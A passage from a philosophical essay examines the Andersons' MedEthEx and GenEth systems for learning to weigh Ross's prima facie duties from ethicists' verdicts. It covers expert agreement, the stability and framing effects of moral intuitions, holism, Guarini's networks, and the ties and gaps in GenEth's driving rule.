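One test of the charge is whether the experts could have learned something from the verdicts. For example, an ethicist might see what the rule implies for a case outside the training set, reject it at first, and accept it after more thought. Or the verdicts might fit only a rule that ranks the duties in an order the ethicist did not expect.

Anderson and colleagues call their principle "philosophically interesting", and the Andersons later said they believed nobody had stated it before. But a principle can be new in its wording without surprising the people whose judgements it summarises. Neither the MedEthEx article nor the GenEth paper describes a verdict that made the team give up a moral view. The closest thing to a surprise is the failure of fixed weights. That failure concerned how duties combine and, at least for MedEthEx's four cases, it depends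 on the scale used.

The team could have made an unexpected result more likely by dividing the work. One ethicist would score the levels, others would give verdicts on plain descriptions of the cases without seeing the scores, and the team would write down in advance which rule it expected. MedEthEx's two open cases would have been a good place to start, because its support for Ross's ranking depends on them.

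### Testing GenEth against other ethicists

Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth's rules with the judgments of five outside ethicists in what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging machines by their answers. Each ethicist answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists chose the action that GenEth's rules preferred in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%.

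One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed all 28 times. The other four, from outside the project, disagreed 3, 3, 4 and 7 times. They therefore agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two actions.

However, about 60% of the questions were training cases. GenEth's answer to those is the verdict it was given, so they test whether other ethicists share that verdict. This is a useful outside check on the claim of consensus, but only the 11 new questions provide evidence of whether the program learned anything. Anderson and Anderson do not report a separate percentage for the new questions. From the totals alone, the outsiders' agreement on them could be anywhere from 61%, if all the disagreements fell there, to 100%.

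Anderson and Anderson say the test shows a consensus because all five ethicists agreed with the system in 17 of the dilemmas and a majority did in the other 11. Those 11 dilemmas drew 17 dissenting answers, with at most two in each, so two ethicists must have dissented in six dilemmas and one in the remaining five. The project's own ethicist never dissented, so the four outsiders split evenly in those six dilemmas. The majority therefore depended on the project's ethicist in about a fifth of the test.

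Refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addresses, was the most contested of the four areas. Anderson and Anderson reply that it is ethically sensitive and that nobody is likely to leave it to an autonomous system. That may be true, but the team had chosen medical dilemmas partly because biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than most ethicists do.

They also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to bring out the relevant features, and it probably would. But the more clearly a question points to the features that the project's ethicist picked out, the less we learn about whether another ethicist would have noticed them.

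A further limit is that the test asked only for verdicts. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, a study comparing people with language models, had three people judge each of 500 short moral scenarios. For some types of scenario, these annotators also chose the principles behind their judgement from a list of ten based on Ross's duties. They agreed with one another on 88% of verdicts. When they explained why an everyday action was wrong, however, the average overlap between their principles was only 0.42, where 1 means identical choices and 0 means none in common. (If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and justice, they share one principle out of three, which gives 0.33.)

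Ethicists may agree about reasons more than these annotators did, but GenEth's test doesn't measure this. Suppose an outside ethicist agrees that the doctor should accept a patient's refusal of a medicine that only eases symptoms, but thinks so because patients should decide for themselves how to handle minor illnesses. GenEth's rule gives the same answer because the benefit is small. The ethicist and the rule would give different answers if the medicine worked very well for a minor illness.

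### Are ethicists better judges of cases?

Hooker and Kim object to relying on intuition at all. They say that an intuition is not itself an argument, and that experiments show morally irrelevant details can change it. They add that autonomous vehicles are built partly to remove human error, so basing the vehicles' ethics on human intuition would be inconsistent. This last point seems weak because drivers often crash from tiredness or distraction, which need not affect an ethicist thinking about a case at a desk.

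The Andersons answer that ethicists have "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters", in a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote. Hooker and Kim reply that ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's, but they concede in a footnote that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not study their intuitions directly.

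Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral Intuitions* that the Andersons' answer works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better, in the sense that irrelevant factors influence them less. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this more directly with the trolley problem. In the Switch case, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can save them only by pushing someone into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of such cases influenced philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

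Their larger follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics from other fields. Some participants read a version of Push in which a trapdoor drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% of those who read Switch first gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 56% of those who read it second.

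Participants also chose between a programme that would save some people for certain and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but 32% did when equivalent options were described by how many would survive. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems did no better.

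The evidence about principles is less consistent. In the first study, participants read the cases and then said whether using a death as a means to save others is worse than causing one as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reported that 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first thought it was worse, against 46% of those who had read Push first. Such a difference would be a problem for anyone hoping to extract principles from experts, but the larger study did not reproduce it, with figures of 59% and 62%.

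Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, offer the Andersons a little more support. They tested five framing effects and found that wording influenced both philosophers and laypeople, with no significant difference in the overall size of the effect. In one case, however, wording significantly affected only the laypeople. In that case, a man can save five swimmers by luring a shark towards a fisherman, and the question mentions either the five he would save or the one he would kill. Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result would not remain significant after a statistical correction for testing several effects.

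None of these experiments concerned refusals of treatment, and bioethicists' verdicts on those may well be steadier than philosophers' opinions about trolleys. But the framing results are relevant to MedEthEx's case 3, where the team counted the cancer patient's last few months both as a harm and as a lost benefit. Philosophers' opinions in the experiment changed depending on which of those two kinds of wording was used.

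Ethicists may also have skills that these experiments did not measure. Someone who has spent years on medical cases should be good at noticing that a relative is pressuring the patient, or that a fear is based on a misunderstanding. This skill would help more with scoring the levels than with deciding which duty takes priority.

### Would the same person give the same verdict again?

A verdict may also change from one week to the next. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In their second study, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with six comparisons repeated throughout. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three comparisons that nearly everyone answered the same way, and 86–88% of the time on the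 three that divided people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people, who changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time on average.

This partly supports the Andersons' policy of training only on cases where experts agree. But in two of the three agreed comparisons, one patient was at least as well placed as the other on every feature. In one of them, the favoured patient would gain 20 years instead of 10, had a dependent while the other had none, could work more, was less obese and had waited just as long. Monotonicity alone would give that verdict, without anyone having to weigh one feature against another. MedEthEx's four cases all involve a conflict between duties, so we can infer little about them from the 99% figure.

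Instability also affects what a program learns. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's answers, error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some participants relied on fewer features over time, either because they were tired or because they had made up their minds, and no one could tell which from their choices alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. GenEth has an advantage here because its ethicist enters the relevant features along with each verdict.

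Unstable answers can change a majority too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of the kind developers use to train language models. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They argue that researchers should check whether people's answers express settled views before combining them. The point applies more strongly to GenEth's panel of five ethicists, where one change of mind would have reversed the majority in six of the 28 dilemmas.

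### When experts disagree

Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They expect this to leave plenty for machines to do, because we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how people should treat one another. They also say that GenEth shows whether ethicists disagree because they see different features, assign them different degrees or give them different weights.

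A merit of the method is that its scores help locate disagreements between ethicists, which a simple vote would not do. Suppose two ethicists disagree about the patient who refuses the antibiotic. If one scores his refusal as fully autonomous and the other doesn't, they disagree about his state of mind or about what autonomy requires. If their scores match, they disagree about how much autonomy matters. But the scores don't explain the disagreement. Hooker and Kim would score a report to the overseer as no violation of autonomy, and GenEth would record the different score but not the theory of autonomy behind it. Anderson and Anderson also don't report using the method to diagnose the 17 disagreements in their own test.

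Hooker and Kim object to the policy of abstaining because a machine may have to act, and "not making a choice is itself a choice". MedEthEx largely avoids this objection because an adviser can leave the decision to the doctor, who would have had to make it anyway. An autonomous machine often can't do this. GenEth's car can only take control or leave the driver in control, so abstaining means leaving the driver in control. When ethicists disagree about which is right, the designer still has to choose a default, with no agreed verdict for the car to learn from.

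Anderson and Anderson suggest that a clause might one day carry a degree of certainty, based on how large a majority of experts agreed on its training cases. An advisory system could use this to warn a doctor that experts disagree. It would not settle what the car should do when experts are evenly split.

Hooker and Kim also see a tension with the Andersons' larger hopes, including breakthroughs on dilemmas that ethicists have not been able to resolve. Anderson and colleagues say the system can learn a principle only to the extent that experts agree about particular cases. It could still apply a rule learned from agreed cases to a disputed one. But an ethicist could accept every training verdict and still reject the result by questioning the assumptions that extended the rule to the new case.

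## Whether the weighing of duties can be put into a rule

Ross thought we could be certain of our duties, but that we have to judge each case individually when two of them conflict. The Andersons want to replace that judgement with a general rule. Even if ethicists agreed on every training verdict, Ross would have denied that their verdicts followed such a rule.

### How Ross settles conflicts

Ross calls the duty not to harm people more stringent than the duty to help them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought that keeping promises, making amends and returning favours generally outweigh producing good. He allows exceptions, such as breaking a comparatively trivial promise for an act of kindness that would do a great deal of good, but he does not define "trivial" or "a great deal".

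Ross advises us to study the situation as fully as possible until we reach the "considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing than the others. We can't simply see that an act is right on the whole, nor can we deduce it from our duties. Even if we knew exactly how much an act would help one person and harm another, "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that it is right or wrong on the whole. Ross compares this to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. We can't work out how beautiful the whole poem is by reasoning from those separate qualities.

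Ross compares prima facie rightness to a property in geometry. A triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, whatever its size. Similarly, the fact that an act keeps a promise counts in its favour, whatever else is true of it. But whether the act is actually right depends on its whole nature, and Ross suspects that every act that helps somebody harms somebody else. We therefore need some luck to do the right thing, though reflection improves our chances.

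Ross found his duties by thinking about particular acts and left the final verdict to judgement. The designers of MedEthEx did the opposite, taking the duties from a textbook and having a program turn the verdicts into a rule. GenEth is closer to Ross's method in that an ethicist adds duties while entering cases, but it also produces a rule for the final verdict.

### The case for a decision procedure

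Anderson and colleagues object that Ross's appeal to intuition lets people rationalise whatever they want to do, since they can always declare that the duty on their side is the most important one. In Anderson and Anderson's example, you have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today, but a friend whose car has broken down asks for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. If you hate ladders, you may judge the duty of gratitude to be stronger because it gets you out of the job. Other people may have no intuition about the case, and telling a machine to use intuition doesn't help it decide.

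John Rawls made a related complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). If two people accept the same principles but weigh them differently, and neither has a reasonable criterion for the weighing, they have nothing left to discuss. Rawls therefore called a theory without such a criterion "but half a conception" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Anderson and colleagues also argue that Ross's theory can be inconsistent, because an act may be right according to one duty and wrong according to another. This objection fails once we distinguish prima facie duties from actual ones. Pietroski (1993), in *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory*, imagines a man called Morty who has promised to meet a friend at the station and finds an injured child on the way. If Morty ought to help the child and ought to be on time, it seems to follow that he ought to do both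 and, if "ought" implies "can", that he can do both, which is false. But Morty has a prima facie duty to do each, and his only actual duty is to help the child. There is therefore no contradiction, although Ross's theory may not settle what Morty should do.

The worry about rationalising is more serious, and a learned rule partly addresses it. Experts with no stake in a particular patient settle the rule in advance, so a busy doctor can't decide on the spot that autonomy matters most today. But she still has to describe the patient, and she can rationalise through the description. If she is determined to argue with a man who refuses treatment on religious grounds, she can report that his decision is not fully autonomous. The rule is still an improvement, because colleagues can compare what she recorded about him with her records of other patients.

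### Can Ross do without one?

In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996), the philosopher David McNaughton argues that Ross's critics dismiss him too quickly. Ross explains many ordinary duties through a few basic ones. For example, we should obey the law because we owe gratitude for its benefits, because we have implicitly promised to, and because laws do good. The basic duties are separate from one another, but so are Euclid's axioms, and we still regard Euclidean geometry as a system.

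McNaughton finds two ideas about weight in Ross. One is that each duty carries some weight. It is wrong to kill one person to save another because the life lost roughly cancels out the life saved, which leaves the duty not to harm as the deciding factor. This explanation does not require harm to outrank benefit in general.

The other, more ambitious idea is to rank promises from casual to solemn and benefits from small to enormous, then hold that only a large benefit can justify breaking even a casual promise, and that no benefit can justify breaking a solemn one. McNaughton isn't sure that Ross believed this, and finds it unattractive for promises, since most of us think it can be right to break even a solemn one. He finds it more plausible for killing, where it would amount to an almost absolute ban on killing the innocent.

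The Andersons' clauses have much the same form, since they state which levels of one duty outweigh which levels of the others. In MedEthEx, a fully autonomous refusal has the role of the solemn promise, because no harm to the patient can outweigh it. So on this reading of Ross, a rule could express his general ranking of duties, though he would still deny that the ranking settles every case.

Jonathan Dancy, a leading critic of moral principles, thinks that Ross offers only a "shapeless list" of duties, with no ranking. Dabbagh (2018), in *The Problem of Explanation and Reason-Giving Account of pro tanto Duties*, disagrees, and attributes to Ross a flexible hierarchy in which some duties usually outweigh others. Dabbagh suggests that people who have studied a case and still can't decide should look at similar cases and consult other people. In his example, a man had seen two boys robbing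 an old woman while he was rushing to a meeting, and a friend asks him to imagine that the victim was his mother. Comparisons like this give people who weigh duties differently something further to discuss, which partly answers Rawls. The Andersons also begin by comparing cases, but they expect the comparison to yield a rule.

### Three claims about how duties combine

People who argue about rules for weighing duties often treat three different claims as one. These claims are easier to tell apart if we imagine giving each action a total score based on its levels on the various duties, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on.

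| Claim | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … | One more level of a duty always adds the same amount |
| Independence | *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … | What a duty adds depends only on its own level |
| Constant direction | *F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …), which never falls when a level rises | What a duty adds may depend on everything else, but it is never negative |

W.D. assumes constant weights, but the proof about linear weights showed that no such weights fit MedEthEx's training verdicts on the Andersons' scale. A sum with differently spaced levels does fit them, so those verdicts are not evidence against independence.

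The best-known attack on independence is Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objects to the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features. Philosophers rely on this assumption when they compare two cases that differ only in that one person kills and the other lets someone die. If both seem equally bad, they conclude that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. But in other equally well-matched pairs, the killing seems far worse. If the argument is valid for both kinds of pair, it leads to contradictory conclusions. Kagan also asks why the effects should add up rather than multiply.

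Clauses don't require each factor to contribute independently of the others. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use alone. Suppose someone is stranded on a sandbank. A passer-by can help her with a boat and a paddle, or with a phone and a signal, but not with a boat and a phone, or with a paddle and a signal. Giving each of the four things a score and adding the scores can't capture this. Both useful pairs would have to score above some threshold, and neither useless pair could. But the two useful pairs contain the same four things as the two useless pairs, so their combined totals must be equal. Two clauses can express the rule, one for each useful pair.

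Even so, the Andersons' clauses retain a little independence, because they compare two actions only by their differentials, which leave out whatever the actions have in common. If a patient will be in severe pain whichever option the doctor chooses, the pain has a differential of 0 and cannot affect how much anything else matters.

Constant direction, which the Andersons' programs assume as monotonicity, remains fully in place.

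### Holism about reasons

Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature which favours an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. He distinguishes an extreme form, in which a feature counts neither for nor against an act outside a particular context, from a moderate form, in which a feature may count one way by default but the context can reverse or cancel this. Dancy is also a particularist. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Jackson, 2016) defines particularism as the view that there are few or no true moral principles and that good moral judgement doesn't need them.

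Ross can accept some examples that sound holistic. McNaughton mentions the card game Cheat, in which players have to lie. Ross derives the duty not to lie from the duties to keep promises and not to harm people, so the duty not to lie can lose its force when neither of those applies. In Cheat, the players have cancelled their implicit promise to be truthful, and nobody is harmed.

This is awkward for GenEth, because some of its driving duties also look derivative. Staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit matter mainly because they protect people and respect the law. On a closed test track, they might not matter at all. An ethicist could give both duties a level of 0 there, but before entering the case into the program, the ethicist would have to recognise that they did not matter.

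When a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, harm to the patient makes no difference to the verdict under MedEthEx's rule. Ross would say that the harm still counts but autonomy outweighs it, while a holist could say that autonomy cancels the harm as a reason for trying again to change the patient's mind. The verdicts fit both descriptions because they record only which action is preferable.

Guarini suggests a way to tell the difference. Suppose a large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave and everyone inside will die unless they get out. In one version they can escape only by killing him, in another only by gravely wounding him, and in a third by asking him to exert himself a little. Someone might think all three acts permissible and still find the killing more like the wounding than like the request. That would be hard to explain if the need to save everyone had cancelled the objection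 to killing. But the Andersons' programs learn only from verdicts and levels, not from ethicists' judgments about which cases seem alike.

### When a pleasure makes an act worse

If a reason always counts in the same direction, it can lose its force in some cases, but it cannot count for an act in one case and against an act in another. Philosophers often illustrate such a reversal with a sadist's pleasure. Suppose an ethicist training GenEth on decisions in a prison has entered suffering as a feature to minimise and pleasure as a feature to maximise.

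In one case, the prison can show either of two films. Nobody will suffer from either, but the prisoners will enjoy one more, and the ethicist prefers that one. In the other case, one of two guards has to search a prisoner, who will find it equally distressing whoever does it. Only one of the guards would enjoy the prisoner's distress, and the ethicist prefers the other.

| Case | Suffering | Pleasure |
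|---|---|---|
| Film: preferred option minus the other | 0 | +1 |
| Search: preferred option minus the other | 0 | −1 |

The differentials are exactly opposite, so any rule that gives the right answer about the film gives the wrong answer about the search. The guard's pleasure is objectionable because of the prisoner's distress, but that distress does not appear in the table because it is the same whichever guard the prison chooses.

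The ethicist can solve the problem by adding a third feature, enjoyment of another person's suffering, with a duty to minimise it. The preferred guard then leads by 1 on this duty, while the two films are equal on it. Both verdicts fit a rule with two clauses, under which an action is preferable if it leads by at least 1 on avoiding cruel enjoyment, or if it leads by at least 1 on pleasure and is no worse on cruel enjoyment.

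Pleasure now counts in favour of an action in both cases, but in the search the cruelty outweighs it. On McNaughton's reading, Ross has a similar view of killing an innocent person. Any good the killing would do still counts in its favour, even if that good can never be enough to justify it. A holist will reply that the cruel guard's pleasure is no reason at all to choose him. The ethicist could accommodate that opinion too, by scoring only innocent pleasures under "pleasure" and giving the cruel guard a 0. With either scoring, whatever is scored as pleasure always counts in favour of an action, so the direction of the duty stays constant.

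### Can any case refute constant direction?

An ethicist can repeat this move whenever a feature seems to count for one act and against another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recommends a similar move for values that don't seem to add up. Suppose you think you ultimately want only to be rich and to be famous, but having both is worth less to you than the sum of the two. Schwarz suggests that you also want not to be both. If all else fails, he says, we can treat a complete description of each possible situation as a single bearer of value, so that the values trivially add up. A learner that gave every case its own feature could fit any set of verdicts in the same way, but it would have no basis for judging a new case.

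Constant direction could therefore mean two things. It could mean that certain features, scored in a certain way, always count in the same direction. Cases can refute that claim, and the film and the search do refute it for the original list of two features, provided that both verdicts are correct. Or it could mean only that *some* list of features behaves like this, which no set of verdicts could refute. The Andersons need the first claim, which is testable, for each rule they learn. When it fails, they revise the features or their levels and keep the general assumption.

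That isn't necessarily unreasonable, because scientists do something similar. Pietroski compares moral principles to scientific laws that hold "other things being equal". A ball that someone pushes north may fail to move north if another force acts on it, and this doesn't refute the laws of mechanics. But an exception needs a real explanation, preferably one that we can test in other ways. When Uranus did not follow its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they then found Neptune. They also proposed an unknown planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but they never found it. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained those irregularities.

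In ethics, the nearest equivalent of looking for the planet is to ask whether a new feature explains our verdicts on other cases. Cruel enjoyment does well on this test because it also explains why we object to someone who secretly films accidents for his own amusement, even if the victims never find out. A feature such as "this particular guard conducts the search" would separate the film from the search equally well, but would explain nothing else. GenEth accepts any feature that removes the contradiction, so the ethicist has to reject the useless ones. A stricter program could set aside some judged cases and keep a new feature only if it improved the predictions for them. If almost every new case needed its own feature, we would have good reason to stop relying on constant direction, although this would not strictly disprove it.

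### Guarini's neural networks

Dancy suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without moral principles. A standard network can learn that a feature counts for an act in one context and against it in another. Guarini took up the suggestion in a 2006 paper on particularism and the classification of moral cases.

Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes Guarini's experiment with the network that learned from short descriptions of Jack killing Jill. Guarini trained the network on 22 cases and tested it on 38 others, which it classified fairly well. But it was sensitive to the choice of training cases, and could acquire a bias for or against one sex if those cases did not treat Jack and Jill in exactly the same way. It also could not reconsider or explain its verdicts, and Guarini thought more developed moral machines would need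 to do both. A network can therefore classify cases without an explicit principle, but classifying cases is only part of how people reason about morality.

Guarini published a larger test in 2013, with 59 training cases and 267 test cases. The network received each case one phrase at a time, starting with who acted and whether they killed someone or allowed someone to die, followed by the motives and consequences. The activity of its 24 hidden units represented the case internally, and a single output classified it as permissible or impermissible. Guarini also trained the network on verdicts for the incomplete parts of each case, which worked much better than using only the final verdict.

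He then examined the hidden units to see whether the features behaved holistically. Some of his cases resemble an example by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. The network classified allowing someone to die to escape such a burden as permissible in all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases. It classified killing someone to escape the burden as impermissible, also in all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases.

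A strong holist could say that "killing to escape a burden" counts against an act as an indivisible unit. Guarini tested the parts separately. Given only that Jack kills Jill, the network classified the case as impermissible. When he replaced "kills" with a meaningless input and kept the escape from the burden, the network classified it as permissible. On the network's internal map, killing generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, and escaping a burden moved it towards the permissible side. By one statistical measure of distance, killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's final output was "impermissible". Guarini concludes that each feature kept its direction, while its strength varied between the two stages of processing.

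This is better evidence that a feature always counts toward the same side than anything in MedEthEx, whose learning program had to assume it. Guarini's network could have learned otherwise. But the evidence comes from a small set of cases that Guarini described and labelled himself. If none of his verdicts required a feature to change sides, the network had no examples of a reversal to learn from. He makes no larger claim, and warns that more complex systems may behave differently.

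Guarini also has an argument against extreme holism that does not depend on the network. If a feature had no usual direction outside a particular case, nothing we learned about it in one case would help us with the next, and we could only memorise verdicts. Any learner that handles new cases must use something it learned from old ones. This argument is compatible with moderate holism. A program could treat a feature's direction as a default and drop it when several reliable verdicts contradicted it. It would need more cases than MedEthEx did, because it could no longer infer with certainty that a doctor who should try again when some harm is at stake should also try again when more harm is at stake.

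### Conflicting rules, rigid rules and narrow dilemmas

Duty-weighting systems were supposed to avoid two standard objections to top-down ethics, that rules conflict and that they are too rigid. They reduce the first problem, since MedEthEx's rule decides between its duties in all 18 possible cases. However, the learning procedure only prevents clauses from contradicting one another in the training cases. In other cases, one action might satisfy one clause while its rival satisfied another, and the rule would then favour each action over the other.

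Weighing duties also only partly answers the charge of rigidity. Kant held that lying is always wrong, even to a murderer who asks where your friend is. A system that weighs duties can allow the lie, because preventing a death may outweigh honesty. But the learned rule itself has no exceptions. MedEthEx *always* accepts a fully autonomous refusal, whereas Ross thinks that promises *normally* come before kindness. If ethicists find an exception, they can add it as a case and retrain the program instead of writing the exception by hand. The rule may still grow longer with each exception, and retraining alone cannot accommodate an exception that violates monotonicity.

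The Andersons can reply that they don't need a rule for all of ethics. Anderson and colleagues claim only that the problem of conflicting duties "can be solved at least in a constrained domain". They expect law, business and journalism each to have its own set of duties, and perhaps its own rule.

Learning a rule from an ethicist's verdicts is a reasonable way to build a medical adviser, and nothing in Ross rules it out. He denied that we can deduce the right act from our general duties, and the Andersons don't try to, since they rely on verdicts about particular cases. Some rule is guaranteed to fit a set of cases this small, because one could list all 18 verdicts. MedEthEx's rule is more interesting than such a list because it is short and the program reached it from only four verdicts.

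But accepting this reply means conceding a good deal. The Andersons also set out to solve a problem in ethical theory, which is how to decide between duties when they conflict. A separate rule for each narrow dilemma does not solve it, because someone still has to choose which rule applies and decide what to do when a situation falls under two of them.

It also still requires Ross's kind of judgement when a case doesn't quite fit the dilemma. Suppose a patient with an infectious disease refuses treatment and will soon return to a crowded household, or has promised his daughter to complete the treatment. MedEthEx has no level for either fact. A doctor has to recognise that this is no longer the simple dilemma the ethicists trained the program on, and then decide how much the household or the promise matters.

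## What the learned rule says outside its training cases

A learned rule can also go wrong in cases that fit its dilemma and need no extra duty, even if its list of duties is sensible. GenEth's driving rule is short enough for us to check by hand whether always counting harm against an action keeps a program from recommending harm.

### Five clauses from six cases

GenEth learned five clauses from the six driving cases. In the table, an action "leads" on a duty if its level is higher than the other action's, and "trails" if it is lower.

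| Clause | One action is preferable to another if it… | Training cases that satisfy the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | leads by at least 1 on staying in lane | 2 |
| 2 | leads by at least 1 on preventing collisions | 4 |
| 3 | leads by at least 1 on preventing harm | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | leads by at least 1 on keeping within the speed limit, and trails by no more than 1 on preventing harm | 5 |
| 5 | trails by no more than 1 on staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm | 1 |

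Anderson and Anderson informally summarise the rule as saying that staying in lane is important, that the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and that it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. The first three clauses go much further than this summary, because each makes an action preferable if it does better than the alternative on a single duty. Under clause 1, an action that keeps the car in its lane better is preferable regardless of what it does to anyone on the road.

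Clause 4 also covers much more than the case it was learned from. The driver in case 5 was far over the speed limit, so taking control scored 4 higher than the alternative on the speed-limit duty, but the clause requires a difference of only 1. If ordinary speeding has a level of −1, as it did for the drive to hospital, then under this clause the car should take control from anyone who is slightly over the limit for no special reason. Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists about a mild speeder, but they do not report which action was preferable under the rule.

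### The pedestrian in the road

In case 6, a person is in the road, and the driver has not begun to brake and cannot change lanes. In a variant of this case, it is too late to brake but the next lane is clear. The car can take control and swerve, or leave the driver to carry on. The levels for harm and autonomy can stay as they were in case 6, and leaving the lane can have a level of −1, as in case 1.

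| Comparison | Staying in lane | Autonomy | Preventing harm | Clause satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving minus carrying on | −2 | −2 | +2 | 3 |
| Carrying on minus swerving | +2 | +2 | −2 | 1 |

Under the learned rule, each action is preferable to the other, which GenEth treats as a tie. GenEth's starting rule also holds in both directions for every pair of actions, and Anderson and Anderson take this to mean that all actions are "equally ethically preferable". The learned rule therefore ranks driving in the correct lane and hitting the pedestrian as highly as driving in the wrong lane and missing them, even when the harm is raised to the most severe level.

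The program could not learn from the six cases that harm matters more than lane-keeping. The two actions differ on lane-keeping only in case 2, where the road is empty and nobody is in danger. No negative example combined better lane-keeping with more harm, so the training data did not require GenEth to add a condition about harm to clause 1.

The rule produces many other ties. In this dilemma, taking control always lowers autonomy by 2 levels, and the two actions can differ on the other four duties in 9 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 3,645 ways. Under the rule, the car should take control in 515 and leave the driver in control in 555. In the remaining 2,575, or 71%, the actions tie. Many of these combinations will rarely occur on a real road, so the percentage does not predict how often a car would face a tie. Still, MedEthEx's rule had no ties in its 18 cases.

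Some ties occur even when no duties conflict. If the car has already taken control and a bale of hay lies ahead, it can stop or hit the bale, and the two actions differ only on the duty to prevent collisions. Stopping satisfies clause 2, as it should. But hitting the bale satisfies clause 5, which has no condition about collisions, so the actions tie although nothing counts in favour of hitting the bale. Monotonicity guarantees only that the rule never ranks a worse action *above* a better one, so the rule can still rank the two equally.

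Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that they used relatively few cases and that the rule does not cover every way its duties might interact. They expect more cases to refine it. Their 2015 paper reprints both the rule and this caveat unchanged. The caveat is fair for a demonstration, and nobody was proposing to use the rule in a car. But the list of duties already included preventing harm, which favored the right action, and the rule still did not protect the pedestrian. More cases will help only if they are of the right kind. More examples of drivers weaving along empty roads, for instance, would not change clause 1.

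### Arvan's test cases

The philosopher Marcus Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* (2018), tries the driving rule on two new cases. In the first, a driver deliberately leaves the lane on an empty road to check for a mechanical fault, as Arvan himself has done. He correctly objects that GenEth would not allow this. The levels are the same as in case 2, so under the rule the car should take control. An ethicist could add a feature for testing the car and enter a new case, but the car would then have to determine why its driver had left the lane.

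In Arvan's second case, two families who are old friends are driving side by side. The first family's driver brakes for a vehicle ahead, and a distracted driver behind is about to cause a ten-car pile-up that may kill six people. The first family's car could prevent the pile-up by steering into the second family's car, but this would kill three children. Arvan thinks GenEth would "almost certainly" steer into the second family's car.

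The clauses do not support that prediction. Steering means leaving the lane, so the option of not steering leads by 2 on lane-keeping and satisfies clause 1. Steering can at best tie, and only if it leads on harm or collisions. Arvan relies on the informal summary of the rule, which does not show that lane-keeping alone is sufficient.

His worry still holds after the correction, however. A tie would still permit the car to kill the children, and only the duty to stay in lane prevents steering from winning outright, which is a poor reason for sparing them. On a road without lanes, that duty would not apply. If someone then scored steering 2 levels higher on preventing harm, because three people would die instead of six, steering would clearly win under the rule.

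Arvan thinks these cases illustrate a general difficulty with moral terms. If designers define the terms strictly, the machine applies them too mechanically. If they leave the terms flexible, it may exploit loopholes, and if it learns their meaning from human behaviour, the results are unpredictable. He thinks GenEth's driving rule has the first problem. But the tie over the pedestrian has a simpler cause, which is that clause 1 has no condition about harm. The ethicist's levels already record that the car would harm the pedestrian, so recognising the harm doesn't require a more flexible concept of it.

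### Three actions in a circle

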